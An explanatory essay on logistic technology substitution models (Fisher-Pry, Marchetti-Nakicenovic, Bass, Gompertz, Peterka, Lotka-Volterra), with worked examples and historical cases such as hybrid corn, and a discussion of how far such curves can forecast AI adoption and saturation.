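# Can logistic technology substitution models forecast the adoption and saturation of AI?

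## What a substitution model forecasts

A logistic substitution model is a formula for forecasting how a new technology replaces an older one. The forecaster records the new technology's market share over several years, fits an S-shaped curve to the figures and extends the curve. The best-known version is the two-technology model, which Fisher and Pry applied to a wide variety of products, including steel, turpentine and paint, in *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971).

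A logistic substitution model would forecast AI adoption by fitting an S-shaped curve to the record of past use. The forecaster would then extend the curve to estimate the year in which AI use becomes widespread and the level at which it stops growing. Generative AI has been in wide use for only a few years, and whether so short a record can support these forecasts depends a good deal on what it measures.

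### The curve

The share (f) is the fraction of a defined market that one technology holds, between 0 and 1: of all the land under corn in a state, say, the part that farmers planted with hybrid seed. A share that follows a logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first and then slows symmetrically towards a ceiling (L), the level at which growth stops. Forecasters also call this the saturation level. The midpoint, or inflection point, is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. In symbols,

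f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where t is the date, m the midpoint and b the growth rate.

The curve's shape follows from the equation df/dt = b·f·(1 − f/L), where f is the share and L is its ceiling. The share grows in proportion to its current size multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. While the share is tiny, its growth compounds at close to b a year. By the midpoint, the proportional growth rate has halved, and near the ceiling it approaches zero.

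If a technology's share f follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its log-odds, ln(f/(1−f)), rise along a straight line with a yearly slope of b. A forecaster can project future shares by extending that line. The log-odds are −2.2 at a share of 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so the takeover time, the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, is 4.39/b. If the ceiling L is below 100%, the forecaster has to plot ln(f/(L−f)) to get a straight line, which requires a value for L first.

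These are the values for a growth rate of 0.5, which means a takeover time of 8.8 years:

| Years from midpoint | Share, ceiling 100% | Log-odds of that share | Share, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.8% | −4 | 1.1% |
| −6 | 4.7% | −3 | 2.8% |
| −4 | 11.9% | −2 | 7.2% |
| −2 | 26.9% | −1 | 16.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 30.0% |
| +2 | 73.1% | +1 | 43.9% |
| +4 | 88.1% | +2 | 52.8% |
| +6 | 95.3% | +3 | 57.2% |
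| +8 | 98.2% | +4 | 58.9% |

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches estimated that Alabama's farmers switched to hybrid corn at almost exactly this rate from about 1948. Iowa's farmers had started about twelve years earlier and switched twice as fast, with a takeover time of a little over four years. Much of the method for studying new technologies comes from this paper, and its corn data also illustrate well what the curve can and cannot describe.

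### Substitution, adoption, intensity and capability

People discussing the spread of a technology often confuse substitution, adoption, intensity of use and capability. Substitution is the shift in share from an old technology to a new one. The adoption rate is the share of a stated population, such as firms, workers or customers, that uses a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much adopters use it, measured for example in hours, spending or, for a language model, tokens (the fragments of text that the model processes). Capability is what the technology can do, regardless of who uses it or how much.

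Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed on the first try. Iowa farmers began with a small part of their land, and only those who first tried the seed late in the process began with a larger part. The proportion of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore higher than the proportion of corn land planted with them. For example, if all the farmers in a county grow the same acreage of corn, and 60% of them plant an average of a third of it with hybrid seed, the adoption rate is 60% but the hybrid share of acreage is 20%.

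Hybrid corn kept improving after the substitution was over. By 1960 hybrids covered 96.3% of American corn acreage, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch, 2008). But when researchers in 1989 and 1990 grew 41 hybrids introduced between 1934 and 1989 side by side in Iowa, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels per acre for each year of later introduction. After 1960, the share of acreage could hardly reflect these gains because it was already close to 100%.

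Firms show the same gap between how many use a technology and how much they use it. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied adoption, or how quickly firms in four industries began to use twelve innovations. The economist Stan Metcalfe reviews this work and its sequels in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. It took five to ten years on average, and often longer, before half the firms in an industry had begun to use an important innovation. Of 30 railroads that Mansfield picked at random, over 70% took more than eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives, and a tenth took more than 14. Metcalfe notes that an innovation's overall spread depends on the product of its spread between firms and its spread within them. For AI the gap could be very wide, since a company that buys a few chatbot subscriptions already counts as an adopter.

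Fisher and Pry modeled the substitution of one technology for another. In a fixed market, the shares of the competing technologies add up to 100%, so the new one can never exceed that share. Fisher and Pry also assumed that it would reach 100%. According to the summary in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979), a substitution that has reached a few percent will proceed to completion along a logistic curve. This assumption sets the ceiling at 100% from the outset, so the forecaster has to estimate only the growth rate and the midpoint.

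A count of users has no ceiling known in advance. A statistical office can report how many firms exist, but nobody can look up how many will ever find a use for the technology, so the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from the same few data points as everything else. Intensity of use may have no meaningful ceiling, because nothing obvious limits the number of tokens a firm can buy. Capability does not involve a market at all. People do fit S-curves to capability data, but the rule that growth slows near the ceiling has no clear meaning there unless someone can say what the ceiling is.

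A technology can take at most 100% of a fixed market, and some take less. Griliches measured the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, a direct measure of substitution, and found ceilings that ranged from 100% in Iowa, Illinois, Indiana and Ohio down to 53% in Louisiana. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, use levelled off at roughly 30% to 60%, because yields were so low and variable that the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Griliches also warned that the ceiling was not "unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn would move it. If the ceiling itself rises along a logistic curve, as Metcalfe points out, the data will follow one logistic built on another, and a forecast from a single fitted curve will be wrong. A rising ceiling seems more likely than a fixed one for AI, because the product that firms are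 deciding about changes several times a year.

### From population counts to technology

The logistic curve is more than a century older than the two-technology model. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published it in 1838, after his teacher, the statistician Quetelet, asked him to look into the known problem that exponential growth eventually leads to impossible populations. Verhulst added a term for resistance that increases as the population grows, and in 1845 he named the result logistic, without explaining why.

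Three estimates of Belgium's maximum population, made by much the same method, ranged from 6.6 million to 13.7 million. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) describes how Verhulst got the lowest by making his curve pass through the country's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845. A similar estimate for France gave 40 million. In 1847 he changed the resistance term and the Belgian ceiling rose to 9.5 million. A later textbook author repeated the estimate with newer figures and got 13.7 million. When Cramer wrote, Belgium had 10.2 million people and France 58.7 million.

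The curve then fell out of use until 1920, when Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, a biologist and a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, rediscovered it without having heard of Verhulst. Griliches took the curve from population studies to technology. He fitted logistic curves to the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, summarizing the data for each place with an origin (the date at which hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling), a slope and a ceiling. He explained the differences between places by profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the densest markets, and farmers switched faster where the gain per acre was larger.

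Griliches found each ceiling by plotting the data on logistic graph paper and trying different values until the points lay roughly on a straight line. He dropped the observations below 5% and above 95% of that ceiling. This is a sensible way to describe a change that has largely happened, and he claimed no more for it, calling the curves a "summary device". It is no use to a forecaster who has only the first few points. The economic historian Paul David observes in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Griliches also offered no theory of why the curve should be logistic. Four decades later, in the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a formula in which time was essentially exogenous, meaning that the share changes only with the passage of time.

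The causes of hybrid corn's spread remain in dispute. In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Dixon (1980) used more recent data and improved estimation to reassess how much of the variation between states profitability could explain. Sutch rejects the view that profitability explains the earliest years of adoption. Using results from Iowa field trials, he argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage in 1936, and that farmers adopted them because of a sustained campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading seed company. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then brought in later adopters. Both accounts are compatible with the same S-shaped curve, so a good fit does not show a forecaster what is driving the growth, which the forecaster would need to know to judge whether it will continue.

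Mansfield's mechanism for the curve assumed that the proportion of hold-outs who switch in a given period depends on how many firms have already switched, how profitable switching is and how large an investment it requires. David describes this as contagion. Users and non-users meet at random, and the probability that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1−P), where P is the proportion of users. Some of the non-users who learn about the technology this way adopt it, which produces the logistic curve. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in speed between the innovations Mansfield studied. Fisher and Pry left out these causes and applied the same curve to market shares, with only two numbers to estimate.

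### Fit and forecast

A forecast of this kind has to predict both when the technology will reach a given share and the level at which it will stop. A close fit to past data doesn't show that the forecast will get either right. Fisher and Pry reported that their curve fitted existing data "remarkably well", and Marchetti and Nakicenovic found consistently close fits in some 300 examples from energy systems. Results like these are evidence that technologies tend to replace one another smoothly. But a curve with two or three adjustable numbers will fit most records that rise smoothly, including ones that later depart from the curve. The proper check is an out-of-sample test, which compares the forecast with data that were not used to fit the curve.

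Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910. In one of the earliest and clearest tests of such a forecast, *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with the next three censuses. The curve was 1.6% too high for 1920, a quarter of a percent too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940, when it gave 136.3 million against a count of 131.4 million. That is a good performance, given that extending the growth rate of the decade before 1910 would have produced about 163 million for 1940, which is 24% too high.

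The forecast of the ceiling was far worse. The original curve levelled off at 197 million. When Pearl and colleagues refitted it with the three new censuses, the ceiling fell to 184 million. The new curve matched the 16 counts from 1790 to 1940 more closely, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million, though they declined to say which curve would forecast better. Cramer, writing in 2003, put the actual population at about 270 million, so thirty more years of data and a closer fit had made the estimate of the ceiling less accurate.

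Pearl and colleagues held that a population would keep to its curve only if the conditions of its growth did not change seriously, and that after such a change they would derive a new curve. This is reasonable in demography but a problem in forecasting, because forecasters can then attribute any miss to a change in conditions. Users of substitution models can make the same excuse whenever a technology departs from its forecast. An out-of-sample test is informative only if the forecaster fixes the curve, the market and the ceiling beforehand and then counts the misses.

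## Fitting the curve to two competing technologies

The two-technology model has only two numbers to estimate because it makes strong assumptions. *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, by Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, lists three that Fisher and Pry stated explicitly. They assumed that many technological advances replace one method of satisfying a need with another, that new technologies often replace older ones completely, and that the proportional growth rate of the new technology's share is, at any moment, proportional to the share the old technology still holds. They also assumed that the constant of proportionality, b, does not change once the substitution has begun.

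The forecast depends mainly on the assumption that a substitution runs to completion once the new technology has a few percent of the market. Without it, a technology with a 5% share could end up at 20% or 100%. A list of past substitutions is a weak test of this assumption, because a technology that stalled at 5% would rarely have made the list.

### From the assumptions to a straight line

If f is the new technology's share, the old one holds 1 − f, and the rule about growth becomes (1/f)·df/dt = b(1 − f), or

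df/dt = b·f(1 − f)

Dividing both sides by f(1 − f) puts everything that depends on f on the left. Since 1/[f(1 − f)] = 1/f + 1/(1 − f), integrating gives ln f − ln(1 − f) = bt + C, where C is a constant. At the midpoint m the two shares are equal and the left side is zero, so C = −bm. This leaves the straight log-odds line:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = b(t − m)

Solving it for f gives the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

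Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, derive the same equation from contagion, the mechanism behind Mansfield's curve, assuming a population of constant size in which nobody gives up the technology. Their derivation describes people adopting a technology, whereas Fisher and Pry's describes products losing sales to other products.

### The procedure

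The forecaster first defines a market in which the two technologies meet the same need, and measures both in the same unit, such as tons of steel. If there is a sizable third competitor, the forecaster needs the multi-technology version of the model. Some buyers may also be locked into the old technology and never switch. *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (Robinson, 1980) gives the example of mechanical fruit pickers, which spread slowly and only where labor was expensive. The forecaster should leave such buyers out of the market or set the ceiling below 100%, because otherwise the model will predict that they switch.

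The next step is to divide the new technology's output by the total for both in each year, and then to discard the years in which its share was below a few percent. A line fitted through those years would be too steep. Marchetti and Nakicenovic explain that a new energy source's share rises very fast at first because outside capital pays for the launch. Growth then pauses and resumes at a slower pace once the source has to cover its own costs. This kink usually comes at 2% or 3% of the market, but natural gas could keep up its early pace to as much as 10%, possibly because it could use existing distribution networks. Where no kink has appeared, Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspect that it is still to come, and they guess the final slope from earlier substitutions in the same system.

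The forecaster then converts each remaining share to log-odds and fits a straight line, a + bt, to them. The slope is b, the midpoint is the date when the line crosses zero (−a/b), and the takeover time is 4.39/b.

Suppose that a new technology's share rises from 5% to 12% in three years. Its log-odds rise from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 to ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.992, an increase of 0.952, so b is about 0.317 a year and the takeover time is about 13.9 years. The share reaches 50% when the log-odds reach zero, which takes another 1.992/0.317 = 6.3 years. It reaches 90% about 13.2 years after the second observation. Between the two observations, the share grew by 34% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100% after another 7.3 years, when the logistic curve gives 58%.

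A straight line passes through any two points, so this example does not test the model. Other ceilings would fit the same two shares just as well.

### Fitting log-odds or fitting shares

With more than two points, the forecaster can either fit a straight line to the log-odds or fit the S-curve directly to the shares. The straight line needs only ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka give a formula for the line that works even when some years are missing. A direct fit needs a computer to search for the best values step by step. In a handbook for the US Department of Agriculture, the economist Day recommended the straight line because such searches sometimes ran into difficulties. Software now does these searches routinely, so convenience is no longer much of a reason to prefer the line.

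The more important difference is how much weight early data get. An error of e in a share of f shifts the log-odds by about e/(f(1 − f)), so an error of one percentage point shifts them by 0.04 when the share is 50% and by about 0.5 when it is 2%. As a result, the least reliable points affect the fitted line most. In the example above, a first share of 4% instead of 5% would cut the takeover time to 11.1 years, and a first share of 6% would raise it to 17.4.

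Fitting the logistic curve directly to the shares minimizes errors in percentage points. The years of fastest growth mostly determine the result, and the early years have little influence because no reasonable curve misses a share of 2% by much. This protects the estimate from noisy early figures, but it is little help to a forecaster who has only early figures. When the shares come from surveys, a good compromise is to fit a straight line to the log-odds and weight each point by n·f(1 − f), where f is the share and n is the number of respondents, because the sampling variance of the log-odds is about 1/(n·f(1 − f)).

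Both methods usually treat the yearly shares as independent observations. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* argues that they are a time series, which makes ordinary least squares inadequate. A technology that is ahead of its curve this year will probably be ahead of it next year too. Ten yearly points therefore contain less information than ten independent ones, and the usual margins of error are too narrow.

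### The original cases

*Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) lists the 17 substitutions to which Fisher and Pry fitted their curve. Twelve of them are below. The growth rates and the dates of 90% substitution are calculated from the takeover times and midpoints.

| New technology / old technology | Takeover time (years) | b (per year) | Midpoint | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
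| Synthetic / natural rubber | 58 | 0.08 | 1956 | 1985 |
| Electric-arc / open-hearth specialty steel | 47 | 0.09 | 1947 | 1971 |
| Water-based / oil-based house paint | 43 | 0.10 | 1967 | 1989 |
| Open-hearth / Bessemer steel | 42 | 0.10 | 1907 | 1928 |
| Sulfate / tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 0.10 | 1959 | 1980 |
| Titanium dioxide / lead and zinc oxide pigments | 26 | 0.17 | 1949 | 1962 |
| Plastic / hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 0.18 | 1966 | 1979 |
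| Plastic / other hulls for pleasure boats | 20 | 0.22 | 1966 | 1976 |
| Organic / inorganic insecticides | 19 | 0.23 | 1946 | 1956 |
| Synthetic / natural tire fibers | 17.5 | 0.25 | 1948 | 1957 |
| Plastic / metal in cars | 16 | 0.27 | 1981 | 1989 |
| Basic-oxygen / open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 0.42 | 1968 | 1973 |

The other five were synthetic fibers, plastic in place of leather, margarine, and detergents in the United States and in Japan.

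Fisher and Pry plotted all 17 substitutions on one chart by measuring time from each one's midpoint, in units of half its takeover time. If T is time in these units, f/(1 − f) equals 9^T for every substitution under the model, so the points should all lie on a single line. Most did, and the main outliers were for rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort to support synthetic rubber pushed its share off the line.

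That result supports the shape of the curve. But Fisher and Pry rescaled each substitution by its own takeover time and midpoint, so the chart does not show whether anyone could have estimated those numbers early on. Seven of the twelve substitutions in the table were also unfinished when the paper came out in 1971, with curves that would not reach 90% until 1973 or later. The boldest of these forecasts was for plastic in cars, with about 6% of the market in 1971 and 90% in 1989. Cars today still consist mostly of metal by weight, even though plastic had, by the model's figures, already passed the few percent that should have guaranteed completion.

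### The Bass and Gompertz curves

The logistic curve is one of several S-curves that a forecaster could fit. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, has one term for people who adopt independently and one for people who imitate earlier adopters:

df/dt = (p + q·f)(1 − f)

f(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

Here f is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, t is the time since launch, p is the coefficient of innovation and q is the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the first equation reduces to the logistic equation with b = q. If p is positive, growth can start from zero, which a logistic curve cannot do, and is fastest when f = ½(1 − p/q), a little below one half. On a log-odds chart the Bass curve is steep at first and then settles to a slope of p + q. This resembles the kink that Marchetti and Nakicenovic attribute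 to launch capital, so a Bass curve may be able to use early data that the logistic procedure discards.

Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, fitted both models directly to the number of home solar installations in Catalonia from June 2016 to May 2024. Their estimate of p was zero, so they preferred the simpler logistic curve. Its growth rate was 1.46 a year, which means a takeover time of three years. Its ceiling was 118,600 installations, about 15% above the number already in place. They could estimate the ceiling because growth had peaked in January 2023, and they argue that good estimates require data from after the peak.

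The Bass model suits first purchases of a new product, particularly when advertising or news reaches people before any of their acquaintances own it. It is less suitable for products that people buy repeatedly. Dattee and colleagues object that it assumes a fixed potential market, no repeat purchases and a product that never changes. The two-technology model can handle repeat purchases because it needs only each technology's share of annual sales, but it also assumes that the product never changes.

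The Gompertz curve was originally a formula for human mortality, and biologists often use it for the growth of plants and animals. With a ceiling L, it is

f(t) = L·e^(−e^(−k(t − m)))

where k is a rate constant and m is here the date of fastest growth. Its growth equation is df/dt = k·f·ln(L/f). Growth is fastest at 37% of the ceiling, and the second half of the curve is much longer than the first. This makes it a natural choice when the last users hold out for a long time. Chen, in *The Test of Technological Forecasting Models*, compared the curves on the spread of home appliances in Japan. The Fisher-Pry curve forecast better when there were many data points and the product could reach 100% of the market, and the Gompertz curve did better when a suitable ceiling could be found.

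Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka also describe a curve by Floyd in which growth depends on the square of the remaining market, and so slows much sooner. In their judgment the logistic forecasts run too high and Floyd's run too low. These are the forecasts that the three curves give for the example above, all with a ceiling of 100%:

| Curve | df/dt | Share at fastest growth | Years from second observation to 50% | Years to 90% |
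|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | b·f(1 − f) | 50% | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Floyd | b·f(1 − f)² | 33% | 8.3 | 37.8 |
| Gompertz | k·f·ln(1/f) | 37% | 9.7 | 26.1 |

More data from the same three years would hardly help to choose between the logistic and Gompertz curves. Halfway between the two observations, the logistic curve gives a share of 7.8% and the Gompertz curve 8.0%, a gap too small for most surveys to detect. A more flexible formula does not solve this problem, because it adds another parameter to estimate from the same few points. For example, the model in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution* (Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller, 1981) lets the strength of imitation vary over time, so that the curve can be symmetrical or lopsided.

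### What determines the growth rate

If the growth rate depended on things that a forecaster could measure at launch, there would be less need to wait for data. Peterka tried to derive it from producers' finances. Suppose that a producer has output P, a cost of c per unit and a specific investment of α, the capital needed to raise yearly output by one unit. If producers pay for expansion out of their own profits, then

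α·dP/dt = P·(price − c)

Output therefore grows at a proportional rate of (price − c)/α. Subtracting the old technology's growth rate from the new one's cancels the price, provided that α is the same for both, and leaves

b = (c_old − c_new)/α

If a new process makes steel for $20 a ton less than the old one, and each extra ton of yearly capacity costs $100, b is 0.2 and the takeover time is 22 years. When buyers will pay extra for a better product, Peterka subtracts the premium from its cost. A new technology that still costs more after this subtraction has a negative b and dies out. Swings in the price affect both technologies alike and so cancel out, which would also explain why market shares follow smoother curves than output does.

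This fits Mansfield's finding that firms adopt an innovation faster when it is more profitable and more slowly when it requires a larger investment. Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, objected that Peterka's model does not apply to market economies because its pricing assumptions belong to centrally planned ones. Spinrad also called it a strategic principle rather than a strictly deterministic model, because people keep adopting less favored technologies alongside more favored ones.

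Costs also change during a substitution. Robinson simulated two competing technologies, each with a learning curve, so that its unit cost falls as its cumulative output rises. The newer technology has produced less, so its costs fall faster. This raises its profits, investment and output, which lowers its costs further. The effect fades as the learning curve flattens. The outcome depends on how the two curves compare in initial cost, slope and the level at which they flatten out. A technology that starts at ten times the cost of its rival cannot attract investment unless it has a niche market. Plastics, for example, replaced expensive materials such as tortoiseshell before they competed with glass and metal.

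Robinson applied the same idea to demand. Buyers get used to a product, its infrastructure grows (as paved roads did for cars) and producers adapt the product to what people want. In the simulations, this market learning usually had a stronger effect than falling production costs, because it raised demand faster than supply, which kept prices and profits high. These results come from a model, not from fits to historical data, but they give reasons why b might change during a substitution.

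Peterka expected learning to lower both the production cost and the investment per unit, so their ratio, and therefore b, would stay fairly steady once a technology was established. This seems to hold better for some industries than for others. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka found that the relative competitiveness of energy sources was stable over long periods, but that research and development changed the relative competitiveness of steelmaking processes enough to reverse earlier trends. In Fisher and Pry's figures for steel, open-hearth furnaces took 42 years to go from 10% to 90% against the Bessemer process, while basic-oxygen furnaces took only 10.5 years against open-hearth ones. A forecaster who followed Marchetti and Nakicenovic's advice and borrowed the older slope would have expected the second change to take four times as long as it did.

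Makers of the old technology can respond to the threat with a burst of improvements, which economists call the sailing ship effect. Dattee and colleagues simulated this response and found that it delays the substitution. In their simulations, sales of the old product could also drop suddenly when a new generation took off, as happened in memory chips and when DVDs replaced videotapes. Classical diffusion models do not reproduce that drop.

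## Fitting the curves to several technologies at once

A logistic share curve either rises or falls, so it cannot describe a technology that gains share and then loses it. Coal took the world energy market from wood and then lost share to oil. While coal was still gaining, a straight log-odds line would have projected an eventual share of 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic faced this problem because energy systems had usually contained more than two important competitors over the previous hundred years, and most sources stopped growing before they took the whole market.

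Grouping a technology's rivals together does not help much, because a technology in the middle of the sequence takes customers from older ones and loses them to newer ones. Its growth depends on which rivals it faces as well as on their combined share. Fisher and Pry's rule uses only the combined share, and Peterka pointed out that the rule cannot hold when there are more than two competitors.

### Marchetti and Nakicenovic's algorithm

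The method began at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. There, Marchetti (1975), in *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, tried to describe energy with rules that had worked for other commodities. The full algorithm of 1979 has five steps:

1. Order the technologies by age and convert their output to shares of the total.
2. Fit a straight log-odds line to each technology over the years in which it was clearly growing or clearly declining.
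3. Find the oldest technology whose share is still growing. Set its own line aside and give it whatever share the others leave, f_j = 1 − Σf_i, where the sum covers all the other technologies. Marchetti and Nakicenovic call this its saturation phase.
4. Calculate this technology's log-odds, y, and follow their slope y′ and curvature y″. The saturation phase ends when the ratio y″/y′ reaches its minimum, some time after the technology's peak.
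5. From that date, let the technology decline along a straight log-odds line that continues from its current level and slope. The next-oldest technology takes over the residual role. Repeat until only the youngest remains or the forecast period ends.

In the fourth step, the ratio reaches its minimum where the path is about as close to a straight line as it will get. A straight log-odds line has no curvature. Just after the peak, the slope is close to zero, so the ratio is very large. It falls as the path straightens, and it can rise again when newer technologies bend the path further down. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose this criterion because it matched a number of past substitutions, and they did not derive it from a theory.

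They also assumed that only one technology saturates at a time and that newcomers have no effect on technologies already in decline, so new competitors take market share only from the residual technology. Nakicenovic (1979) turned the procedure into a computer program in *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model*. The program fits the lines by ordinary least squares but also accepts growth rates that the user enters.

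### A worked example

Suppose technologies A, B and C entered a market in that order. A now holds 30%, and its log-odds are falling by 0.10 a year. C holds 10%, and its log-odds are rising by 0.15 a year. B has the remaining 60% and is still growing, so it is the residual technology.

A's log-odds start at −0.847 and reach −1.847 after ten years, which means a share of 13.6%. C's go from −2.197 to −0.697, a share of 33.2%. That leaves about 53% for B. The same calculation for other years gives these shares:

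| Year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 24.1% | 61.1% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 53.1% | 33.2% |
| 15 | 8.7% | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 25.5% | 69.1% |
| 30 | 2.1% | 7.0% | 90.9% |

B's share peaks near 61% around year 3 and falls to about a quarter in year 20, although the forecaster did not fit a curve to B's own data. If the forecaster had instead extended B's log-odds at their initial slope, the three shares would have totaled 148% in year 20.

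The forecast for B depends heavily on C's growth rate, which is usually estimated from the fewest data points. If C's log-odds rose by 0.10 a year instead of 0.15, B would have 49% of the market in year 20. If they rose by 0.20, B would have 9%.

In this example the saturation phase lasts until about year 30, when B has only 7%. The timing matters more with a fourth technology, D. Suppose D starts with 3%, taken from B, and its log-odds rise by 0.20 a year. If B remained the residual, the lines for A, C and D would add up to more than 100% soon after year 15, and B's share would be negative. The algorithm avoids this by ending B's saturation phase in about year 9, when B has 41%. C then becomes the residual and grows more slowly than it would on its own line. B's share in year 10 is about 35%, compared with 53% without D.

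### The authors' cautions

Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned, among other things, about the kink at 2% or 3% of the market, where a subsidized start gives way to slower growth. If a forecaster fits a line to the years before the kink, the error carries over to the residual technology.

The model also cannot predict when a new technology will appear, which limits how far ahead it can forecast. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought this still left room for long forecasts of world energy, where a new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. They advised more caution where this growth took only 20 or 30 years, as in West Germany. By the same reasoning, a forecast for products that rise and fall within a few years would quickly go out of date.

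They considered nuclear power the weakest point of their projections. They had a starting point for its curve but no way to determine the slope, so they chose a cautious slope that gave nuclear 6% of world energy in 2000 and a slightly more optimistic one that gave it 10%. A guessed curve like this looks as smooth on a chart as one fitted to a century of data.

The algorithm forecasts shares, not quantities. Marchetti (1984), in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, admitted that he had found no equally strict logic for the size of the market, and assumed that energy use would grow by 3% a year. He also argued against a return of coal, since no substitution he had analyzed had shown a revival. Those past cases are evidence, but the algorithm adds none, because it keeps a technology on a falling line once its decline starts, whatever happens to its costs.

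### Peterka's economic derivation

Peterka's derivation for two technologies, in which subtracting one producer's growth rate from the other's cancels the market price, works for any number. If technology i has unit cost c_i, and every technology requires the same investment α for each extra unit of yearly output, then for any pair

d/dt ln(f_j/f_i) = (c_i − c_j)/α

With n technologies there are n − 1 independent equations of this kind, and the last one comes from the fact that the shares add up to 1. If costs and investment stay constant, the logarithm of the ratio between any two shares changes along a straight line. The solution is

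f_i(t) = f_i(0)·e^(s_i·t) / Σ_j f_j(0)·e^(s_j·t), with s_i = −c_i/α

With two technologies, this law gives Fisher and Pry's curve. With three or more, a technology in the middle can rise and then fall without a rule for passing the residual role from one technology to the next. Peterka called Marchetti's early version of the algorithm "first in, first out" and regarded it as a good approximation to this law.

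The accuracy of the approximation depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. In the example with A, B and C, let s_A be 0.0825 below s_B and s_C be 0.1225 above s_B, so that all three shares initially change at the same speeds as before. Peterka's formula then puts B's peak at 61%, a little after year 3, as the algorithm does. But it gives B 56% in year 10 and 33% in year 20, while the algorithm gives 53% and 25%. The starting data are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the formula.

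Peterka's version needs only n − 1 growth parameters for n technologies if they all require the same investment per unit of output. Otherwise it needs 2(n − 1), and the equations also include the growth rate of the whole market. With two technologies, he found that the log-odds line stayed nearly straight during the takeover even when one required twice the investment of the other. The derivation also requires each technology to finance itself in the long run, so it doesn't apply to a technology that is permanently subsidized.

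The theory can replace a guessed slope with one calculated from costs. Peterka tried this for nuclear power. A West German ministry put the investment at 1,150 marks per kilowatt for nuclear plants and 755 for gas plants, and the yearly production costs at 552 marks per kilowatt for nuclear and 657 for gas. A second assessment compared nuclear power with oil and was much more favorable to nuclear power on running costs, but less favorable on investment. The two forecasts were fairly similar, which Peterka took as a sign that the process is very stable. A safer conclusion is that the two assessments happened to imply similar growth rates. A slope calculated this way is reliable only if the cost estimates are accurate and hold for decades.

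Spinrad built two alternatives to Peterka's model. They apply to market economies, where investors can raise outside capital at a going rate. All three models have the same mathematical form, but they make different predictions for a market that has stopped growing. In Spinrad's versions the market shares stop changing, while in Peterka's a technology with low running costs takes over very rapidly. A good fit to data from a growing market would not show which model is right.

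### Competition between species

Peterka's equations belong to a family that biologists use to describe species competing in an ecosystem, the Lotka-Volterra equations. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, writes them for market shares as

df_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij·f_i·f_j, with a_ij = −a_ji

where a_ij is the rate at which technology i gains on technology j. With two technologies the equation reduces to df/dt = b·f(1 − f). Peterka's model is the case in which every a_ij equals s_i − s_j. *Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations and the mechanism of technological substitution* (1989) shows that several other substitution models are also special cases.

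In the general version, each pair of technologies has its own rate. Three technologies have three rates and ten have 45, compared with two and nine in Peterka's model. Few records of market shares are long enough to estimate 45 rates. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) concludes that the time a changeover takes depends on the pair of technologies, not on either one alone.

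This is a problem for Marchetti and Nakicenovic's algorithm, which gives each technology its own line. The resulting curves, which Marchetti described as simple solutions of the Lotka-Volterra equations, solve them exactly for two technologies but generally only approximately for three. In the worked example, A's line implies that A loses ground to C at a rate of 0.10, while C's line implies that C gains on A at a rate of 0.15. These rates should be equal, and the algorithm absorbs the difference in B's share.

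The equations also tend strongly towards monopoly. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's power sector, simulates a market in which one technology starts with a 97% share and three newcomers with 1% each. The newcomers first grow almost exponentially at the old technology's expense. Then they compete with one another, and after several decades the cheapest one has the whole market. This always happens when costs are constant and shares have no limits. But *Comeback kids* (2014) points out that substitution is not always complete and that several generations of a technology often coexist. The modeler can reproduce this by limiting shares, as *FTT:Power* does in another run that caps two of the newcomers at 20% and 30%, but has to know the limits in advance.

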